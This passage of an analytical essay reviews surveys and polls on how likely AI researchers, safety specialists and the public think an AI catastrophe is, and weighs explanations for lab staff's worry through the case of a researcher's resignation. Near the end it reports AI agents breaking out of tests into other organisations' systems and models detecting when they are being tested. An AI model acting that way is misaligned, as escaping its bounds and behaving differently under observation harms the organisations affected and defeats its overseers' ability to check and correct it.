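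The surveys probably underrepresent staff at the leading labs, because the team draws its list from venues where those labs publish less than they used to. The surveys are therefore least reliable on the people whose beliefs are most debated.

Dietterich also objected that most respondents were not carrying out a careful risk analysis and that nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks the surveys are useful mainly because they clearly show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. The surveys are good evidence of that worry, but they don't show that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

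### Asking an open question

Asking people about extinction in a survey makes them think about it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive. Of the 4,260 completed surveys they analysed, 3,718 included an answer to that question. They sorted these answers into about fifty categories.

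Only 3.4 per cent of researchers named existential risk, fewer than named hype. The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

The 3.4 per cent figure depends a little on how the answers were sorted. Another 4.0 per cent worried about alignment and control, and 1.0 per cent about people losing their power to act. Adding the 2.0 per cent for "advanced AI" and the 1.6 per cent for unspecified "safety" brings the total to 12 per cent. This is an upper limit, because an answer could go into as many as three categories and some of these people had milder outcomes in mind. But a rationalist would say that someone who fears "making increasingly high-stakes decisions" with misaligned AI is worried about roughly the right thing.

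The two teams criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the open survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent and left out a fifth of the completed forms. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and 4,260 out of 99,516 is about 4 per cent. With a response rate that low, the sample could differ from the field in ways nobody can check.

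Their results are still compatible, because a researcher can worry mostly about misinformation and, when asked, put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent. Answers to the open question reflect what is on researchers' minds, and by that measure only a minority were concerned with catastrophe in 2024.

It also found that 5 per cent of researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

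### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at the beliefs behind estimates of the risk to find out why people with similar training disagree so much. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference, and 111 (10 per cent) replied. He also wrote to doctoral students, a few of his own contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship he belonged to.

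Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They would also like general AI sooner. People in the second see AI as an agent that might escape control. They expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

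Safety researchers were much more doubtful than academics that we can always turn AIs off. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.29 for that claim, while academics averaged 2.93. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the exact gap means little, but its direction is unsurprising.

Field's most quoted result is that 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Together these come to about 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can want researchers to worry about catastrophe while thinking that the press exaggerates the danger.

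He also reports that few experts know the safety literature. According to his abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to survive and gather resources. His detailed results contradict that figure, because 37 per cent knew at least a little about the idea, while the other 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Either way, most of these experts had not studied one of the main premises of the argument for catastrophe.

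The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. It might, but people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the ideas silly rarely read further. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

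### How much the question matters

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2042, but their median answer for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task can do every job.

The extinction questions show a smaller effect of the same kind. In 2023 the team randomly gave some researchers a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general version. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*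 (Felton, 2024) reported that between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the version, put the chance in double figures. When the question was about "extremely bad" outcomes in general, 38 per cent did.

Another team produced a far larger change by first telling respondents about some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asking for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts says the answers were nearly a million times lower than when people gave percentages. A reduction that large would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million. Grace doubts that the researchers she surveyed were confused in this way, because someone who thinks a risk is one in a million would naturally write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work. But if a different format can change anyone's answer that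 much, some people who give a p(doom) don't have a definite number in mind until they are asked.

The word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 in a business-as-usual scenario. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts see a serious chance of AI catastrophe within five years, but readers who took that to mean extinction would be badly misled.

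Self-selection can matter even more than wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question that Grace had asked researchers in 2023. Before anyone had spoken, the attendees' mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with the researchers' 16.2. Most of the gap probably arose because people already worried about AI were more likely to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys.

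### Researchers in October 2026

By the autumn of 2026, researchers had much more evidence to judge from. Between 1 and 9 October, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7 per cent wanted to pause it, and a quarter preferred to keep the current pace.

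About 55 per cent wanted to slow down or stop. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly ten points either way, so the true figure could easily be below half. They also answered just after the heads of two leading labs had called for a slower pace.

In December 2024, 34 per cent preferred a slower pace, and the apparent rise since then may well be real. The estimates of danger don't show a similar rise. A little over 40 per cent of the Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, compared with 51 per cent in 2024 who said the same of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. The surveys differ in their samples and questions, so this is weak evidence. But it is plausible that the summer's events changed what researchers wanted done more than how likely they thought the worst outcome was.

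Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent of the respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. While 22.3 per cent thought AI as capable as a well-trained person already existed, 52.4 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

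### Safety specialists and LessWrong's readers

People who work on AI safety are much more pessimistic. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent.

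The difference from the researchers' 10 per cent is larger than it looks, because the question put to the researchers had no deadline. But the summit's question covered every cause, not just AI. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment much more likely, adding that a future without human control might not be bad.

These leaders had chosen careers in preventing such disasters, so they were unlikely to think them improbable. A critic from the same field objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one set of ideas, circulated memos by the most prominent guests, and then polled the group. An organiser replied that many guests had probably made up their minds long before. But the guests did not simply repeat the rationalists' argument. On average they slightly favoured spending less of the field's resources on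 the danger of AI systems seizing power by themselves, and 73 per cent wanted more spent on the danger of people using AI to seize it.

In LessWrong's early years, most of its readers did not consider AI the greatest threat to humanity. In 2012 Scott Alexander surveyed nearly 1,200 of them and asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity by 2100. About 23 per cent chose an engineered pandemic. Environmental collapse came second, and unfriendly AI was third with about 14 per cent, just ahead of nuclear war. The survey took place ten years before ChatGPT, and readers may well rank AI first now. But it shows that someone could absorb the community's habits of thought without putting AI, its founder's main fear, at the top of the list.

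### What lab staff signed and said

The largest public expression of opinion by lab staff is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026. Its text, as reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is more cautious than a call to slow down, which is how people often describe it. The letter starts from the companies' own belief that they could soon automate AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that AI will then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. It concludes that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

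The letter also explains why its signatories don't simply stop. Each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. The letter's request builds on existing work to monitor the release of new models. A person could sign it without believing that a catastrophe is imminent, and while hoping that nobody will ever need to pause.

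About 1,300 employees of American labs signed. It is hard to say what share of the staff that is, because the total depends on whether one counts sales staff and lawyers, and on which Google employees one counts as part of Google DeepMind. The signatories would be 13 per cent of a combined staff of 10,000, or 6.5 per cent of 20,000. But OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ thousands of people, so most lab employees evidently did not sign.

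Colleagues who didn't sign the letter didn't necessarily disagree with it. Some may not have seen it, some may have worried about their jobs, and others may have thought it too weak. Those who did sign may not have feared extinction, which is never mentioned in the paragraphs that make the letter's case. Someone worried only about cyberattacks could have signed in good conscience. The letter is good evidence that at least 1,300 people inside the industry think AI might soon move too fast to control.

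Individual statements are more explicit, but they come from fewer people. After Coxon resigned, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He added that it was "literally my day job to think about how to stop that", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI worried more broadly that AI could go badly in several ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all at the present pace.

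The non-profit Palisade Research has also filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and published 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade warns viewers that the group isn't representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because a lab pays her.

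This evidence shows that some senior people at several labs sincerely think AI might kill everyone, but not that most of their colleagues do. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the danger. A confidential survey of every employee at one lab, with a response rate of 70 or 80 per cent, would reveal more about how common the belief is than another hundred interviews. The companies could run one now, though they might be reluctant to publish the results before selling shares.

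### Programmers and the public

None of these surveys was designed to sample ordinary software engineers. Someone who writes payroll software has usually not published an AI paper, attended a summit or worked at a lab, so the results don't show what such people think about extinction. General surveys of programmers, such as Stack Overflow's annual survey, have included questions about whether AI threatens their jobs, which is a different issue. People who say that programmers as a whole are terrified of AI, or that they laugh at it, are probably generalising from the programmers they know.

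The nearest evidence comes from the researchers in the open-question survey who worked for companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found them more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype or jobs as their own main worry. This is little evidence that working in the industry makes people fear extinction, though these respondents are researchers, not technology workers in general, and the survey is from 2024.

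The American public has become worried too. Public First polled about 2,100 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. Kommersant's *Politico* reports that 17 per cent thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half the adults in each of the five other Western countries polled also saw at least a moderate risk. One person might call a 2 per cent risk "moderate" and another might use the word for 40 per cent, so the poll can't show whether the public's p(doom) is higher than the researchers'.

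Americans also want AI to slow down, though how many depends on the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults a few days later, 64 per cent called the present pace too fast and 8 per cent wanted it faster, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent of Americans favoured a pause and 31 per cent preferred to carry on. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked likely voters about a bill that would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules. It found that 68 per cent supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans.

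The news certainly contributed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed reports of the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, so many of them may have been repeating what the labs had just told them. But Data for Progress published its results the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have polled people earlier. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been in the papers for weeks.

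The public was gloomier than the experts even before that. O'Donovan's team compared the researchers it surveyed with the public in a British government survey from 2023, and found that 9 per cent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. In an American survey by the Pew Research Center in 2025, which Portfolio also cites, 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. In the British comparison, both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. The researchers differed mainly in expecting more good to come of AI. Fewer than 1 per cent of them thought it couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

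## What explains those beliefs

Surveys show roughly how many AI researchers fear a catastrophe, but not where the fear came from. People who argue about this usually have one of five explanations in mind. More than one can be true, even for a single engineer, but each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Rationalist arguments persuaded people | Worry rises after people hear the argument, even if they have never worked with an advanced model |
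| Worried people chose AI jobs | Lab staff were already worried when they were hired, and the job changed them little |
| Donors and advocates organised the alarm | Worry is concentrated among people whom the donors support, and fades when the money stops |
| Companies profit from making AI sound powerful | People with something to sell sound the most afraid, and are calmer in private |
| The systems themselves gave cause | Worry rises after new abilities or failures, even among people who had dismissed the argument |

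### An hour with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. He presented the case for expecting AI to cause human extinction in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. The audience had the last 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

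They could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. On average, these people's estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The change depended on how much they already knew about the argument:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change |
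|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The persuasion explanation predicts this pattern, since the argument changed the minds of people who hadn't heard much of it and had little effect on those who knew it well. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

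Before the lecture, people who knew a great deal about the argument were no more worried than people who knew a little. This result fits less well with the idea that learning about the argument makes people afraid. Perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend an evening lecture about extinction were already unusually anxious, in which case we can't learn much from the comparison either way.

The study also had no control group that heard a different lecture. The second survey came straight after the first speaker's hour-long case, so some people may have felt they ought to be more worried, and the study did not check whether the change lasted a week. Forty people who answered the first survey did not complete the second. If they were less persuaded than the rest, the true effect was smaller. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Few people in the audience were probably AI engineers,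 since thirteen of the 89 were retired and about a quarter worked in science outside universities. The study is decent evidence that the argument can raise a newcomer's p(doom) within an hour, but very little evidence of how many people at the labs acquired theirs that way.

### Who takes the job

Even if nobody ever changed their mind, staff at AI labs could be more worried about AI than other engineers are. Suppose one engineer in ten is seriously worried, and worried engineers are three times as likely as the rest to join a lab. For every 3 worried recruits there will then be 9 others, so a quarter of the lab's staff will be worried on their first day.

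One reason to expect this is that the career-advice group 80,000 Hours has for years encouraged people who fear AI to work at the labs and change them from within, as Goertzel (2026) points out in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. (He builds AI and has opposed the rationalists' argument since 2010.) But the labs also recruit people who are excited by AI or want to be rich, and there seems to be no survey of what recruits believed before they started.

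Beliefs at a lab also depend on who leaves. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* counts twelve departures with public complaints since 2021, beginning with the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Some of the complaints had little to do with extinction. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran robotics at OpenAI, left over its agreement with the Pentagon. But when worried people move from one lab to another, the average level of worry falls at the first and rises at the second, even if nobody changes their mind. This may partly explain why Coxon found the danger better understood at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

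Selection can only explain where worried people end up. They must have become worried for some other reason, usually an argument or something they saw a machine do.

### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration took up the third explanation. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the Trump adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations, as Scribner reported. Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

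A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. The adviser also complains about veganism, abortion and concern for shrimp, none of which is relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

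The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, gives the charge more substance. The strongest version of the charge starts with a few rich donors, who have spent years funding the institutes that study AI risk and the campaigns that lobby about it. Two research groups with close ties to effective altruism, METR and Redwood Research, wrote the first independent report on the attack on Hugging Face. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the lab employees' letter. When Coxon resigned, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and Encode's general counsel was among the first to share it. Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace. Within two months a member of Congress could have heard from investigators, lab staff, campaigners and a chief executive without realising how many of them knew one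 another.

Much of this is probably true, but the details about money are less solid than they look:

- The Review has Jaan Tallinn founding and leading the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's backers. He was one of several founders, and Max Tegmark has long been its president. Its largest gift, nominally worth more than $600 million, came from Vitalik Buterin, who has criticised both camps.
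- For METR, the Review names no donor. It relies on the founder's EA Forum account, the student society she started, and the organisation that incubated METR.
- Steven Adler of Guidelight appears as a former employee of a group run by a "fellow effective altruist", Jason Crawford. Crawford is known for promoting progress studies, and in 2021 he was asking on the EA Forum why the two movements disagreed. The Review leaves out that Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI, which is a more obvious source of his concern.
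- It also lists Anthropic among the top contributors to two congressmen who introduced AI bills in July. American companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so such money comes from employees or political committees.

Even accurate links of this kind are weak evidence when a field has few donors. Suppose one foundation funds 60 per cent of all AI safety groups. The chance that at least one of five randomly chosen groups takes its money is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. An investigator would therefore find the foundation behind almost any campaign, including one it knew nothing about. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes right-wing influencers following the money after Coxon's post and repeatedly arriving at effective altruism, which they would have done whether or not anyone had coordinated anything.

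Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that the White House has the wrong group. He says it is really after the rationalists, and that effective altruism is a largely separate movement that joined the discussion once the basic ideas were in place. AFP's account in The Standard's *Effective Altruism* supports him, tracing much of the movement's focus on AI to the rationalists. Smith is right about the ideas, but the charge is also about money and organisation. Donors linked to effective altruism did matter there, as Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show.

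Effective altruists mostly reply by pointing to their other work. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP, in a report published by Khaleej Times, that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the movement exists to frighten people about AI, but it doesn't answer the Review, because donors can give most of their money to fighting malaria and still provide a large share of the budget of a field as small as AI safety.

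FTX's collapse in November 2022 provides a rough test of whether donors were sustaining the alarm about AI. The collapse cut off one of the cause's two largest sources of money, yet the alarm grew enormously over the next six months. The test is imperfect because Open Philanthropy kept giving and ChatGPT appeared the same month. But the timing suggests that a famous product did more to raise alarm than a few hundred million dollars would have.

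### Is the fear good for business?

Talk of AI catastrophe could attract investors, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. It could also persuade politicians to let the leading companies write rules that keep out smaller rivals. Critics on the left popularised this idea, and some Republicans, including JD Vance, have since put forward versions of it.

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the claim that talk of extinction is good for business by looking at who in the industry talks about it. If the claim were true, he reasoned, the heads of the biggest technology companies should be doing a lot of it. Apart from Elon Musk, hardly any did. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos thought the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips and has perhaps gained more from AI than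 anyone, said he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. Sam Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and by November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety rules on them.

Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry, but weaker evidence against a narrower charge about the new labs. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers, whereas a new lab had to give investors and engineers a reason to choose it. The claim that AI would be the most important and dangerous invention in history was a good reason. Altman's change of tone also fits this narrower charge. Lovely's evidence of what founders believe privately includes testimony from an unnamed lab employee who had talked to many of the people involved and thought the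 concern was usually genuine. That testimony has some value, but employees have reasons to think well of their bosses.

The evidence from 2026 mostly counts against the marketing explanation. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported that, according to Coxon, many executives choose moderate words for the press and "express fear privately", the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, a remark that a marketing department would probably not have approved and that Stanciuc (2026) quotes in full in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model that had looked too dangerous in testing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a form of advertising,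 but withholding it also means giving up sales, which a company eventually needs.

The part about regulation is harder to dismiss. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, *AI #191*, that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that was similar to one already before them but weaker. A company might do this to get mild rules it could easily live with, however worried its leaders were, but not if it only wanted to frighten politicians into strict ones.

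This explanation covers what companies say, not what their engineers believe. The same newsletter mentions that 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect its model Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2027. Some of them may have absorbed their employer's optimism, and anyone who believes a machine will soon be that capable has more reason to fear it. But staff who own shares also have a motive to believe that the machine will stay under control.

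### Hinton, Bengio and the evidence of the machines

The best-known people to change their minds because of AI systems are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

Hinton already thought superhuman machines would be hard to control. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but that he didn't expect superhuman machines before 2070. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely, and said he no longer thought such machines were thirty to fifty years away.

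His reasons were technical. He had been looking for ways to make computers learn more as brains do, and he came to suspect that digital machines already learned better. A large language model had about a trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the model held far more factual knowledge than any person. A thousand copies of a digital model can also each train on different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy has learned from all of it. People have to share what they know in words, which is very slow.

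The point about sharing seems right. The comparison of connections is less convincing. A model may know more only because it has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that text.

Bengio had heard arguments about AI risk for years. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now thought it might be a few years or a couple of decades away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his estimate. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might be harmful, and he thought this had kept him from taking the problem seriously.

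Hinton and Bengio both entered the field decades before they became worried about AI, so worry did not lead them to choose AI jobs. Hinton left his job at Google before he spoke out, and Bengio worked at a university. Donors linked to effective altruism helped pay for Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, in 2025, two years after he changed his mind.

Seeing the new AI systems changed both men's view of when superhuman AI would arrive. It gave them much less evidence of what such an AI would do, because neither had seen a superhuman machine try to take control of anything. Their expectations about that came from an older argument, which Hinton had accepted in outline eight years earlier. People who don't already expect an intelligent machine to want power can watch it become more intelligent without becoming afraid. LeCun, who knows the technology as well as the two men do, saw the same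 systems and still thinks the fear is misguided.

Lab staff had more evidence for these beliefs in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models noticing when they are being tested was once science fiction but had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that the reasoning of advanced models was becoming harder to examine. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within a decade at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

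These people were describing their own work, which makes their reports valuable but also means they may have known what to look for. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial in Hindustan Times, notes that many recent incidents resemble scenarios on effective-altruist blogs from years ago. The bloggers deserve credit for that, but engineers who had read those blogs would recognise the pattern at once, while others might see an ordinary security failure. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, wasn't won over by Coxon. Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon* reports that he likened asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning engineer about climate change.

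### Jacob Coxon as a test case

Coxon came across the argument before he worked on AI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford. After Cambridge, he joined a circle of rationalists in London and lived at Newspeak House, a residential college for people interested in technology and politics. It also says that AI systems themselves impressed him, from AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 to GPT-3, which he called "really the 'wow' moment". He joined OpenAI in 2023. He says he relates to the rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

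This fits the persuasion explanation well and rules out the simplest version of the last one, in which an engineer with no earlier fears about AI is suddenly horrified by his own work. Goertzel stresses this point, describing Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who entered the labs to change them from inside and chose when to speak out.

Goertzel is right that the fear came first, but the rest of his account fits Coxon badly. Coxon spent three years making models more capable. A friend tried to talk him out of the work because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety, and he moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. These would be very strange choices for someone who had joined the labs to slow them down. He may instead have found AI exciting and assumed, as he says he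 did, that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

Goertzel also cites a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities. Goertzel admits that the claim amounts to online gossip, because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. If the claim is true, donors helped a young man interested in the long-term future before he had a job in AI. That would be some evidence for the pipeline in the White House memo, but it wouldn't show that anybody told him to resign four years later.

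Coxon planned his resignation. Kleine Zeitung reports that he drafted the thread in advance, revised it with a friend and asked about ten people to share it, hoping it would go "a bit viral". It also says he had been on X since January, whereas The Stanford Review says his account was less than a week old. He told The Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement. *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (Althouse, 2026) points out that this doesn't rule out help from individuals, which he did have. His well-connected friends help to explain why so many people saw the post, but not why he believed what it said, and he could have planned the publicity and still been sincere.

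Coxon's financial choices are evidence against a profit motive. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and he may have lowered its value by accusing the company of gambling with people's lives. Giving up that much is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he is right, since people have made larger sacrifices for false beliefs.

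His colleagues' agreement makes it very unlikely that he was a lone eccentric or a plant, but it doesn't show why they share his beliefs. They would agree with him if they had all read the same books, if the lab attracted worried people, or if they had all seen the same alarming behaviour. His own circle shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Three of the six members of his British mathematics olympiad team went on to work at AI labs, including Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August and later warned that humanity might not survive the race. The two men have a mathematical education, an employer and a summer of bad news in common, and perhaps much of their reading.

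The main question is why he resigned in 2026, about ten years after reading Bostrom. The obvious explanation is that the systems changed. He says that models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected, and he cited the recent break-ins as evidence of the danger. But he had also moved in May to Anthropic, where more of his colleagues took extinction seriously, so his colleagues and his evidence changed at about the same time. It seems that the book gave him the idea and events persuaded him that it was urgent. It is unclear how much his new colleagues contributed.

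### A study that could tell them apart

To settle this, researchers would have to start interviewing people before they become famous, because afterwards they have a set story about how they came to their beliefs. Researchers could recruit several thousand students of computing and mathematics before their first jobs and ask them every six months for their p(doom), always in the same words. They would also record what the students read, who their friends are, which groups have given them money, and later what models they work with and when their shares vest.

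The first thing to measure would be how worried people already are about AI catastrophe on the day they join a lab. Suppose that after three years 40 per cent of the lab staff are seriously worried, compared with 15 per cent of the engineers who went elsewhere. If 30 per cent of the lab staff were already worried when they joined, selection accounts for 15 points of the 25-point gap, and something that happened at the lab accounts for the other 10.

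The order of events would help divide those 10 points among the possible causes. If engineers become worried after reading the argument or making worried friends, that supports persuasion. If they become worried after getting access to an unreleased model, and those who have never read Yudkowsky change as much as those who have, the systems explain more of the change. If worry rises after a grant or a fellowship, that would suggest that donors matter, and if it falls as people's shares become valuable, that would suggest that money makes them calmer.

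The influence of friends would be the hardest to measure, since two worried friends may have influenced each other or may have become friends because they were both worried. Surveying people about their beliefs often enough to see who changed first would help. Comparing applicants whom a lab narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would also help, since the two groups should have started out much alike.

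Only a few graduates in a hundred would ever join a leading lab, so the researchers would need to recruit heavily among applicants, and the labs would have to let their staff answer. It is also rather late to begin, because after the autumn of 2026 it would be hard to find a mathematics student who hasn't heard that AI might kill everyone. The study could still measure how much more of the argument people had absorbed, but it would have almost nobody who had never heard it to compare them with.
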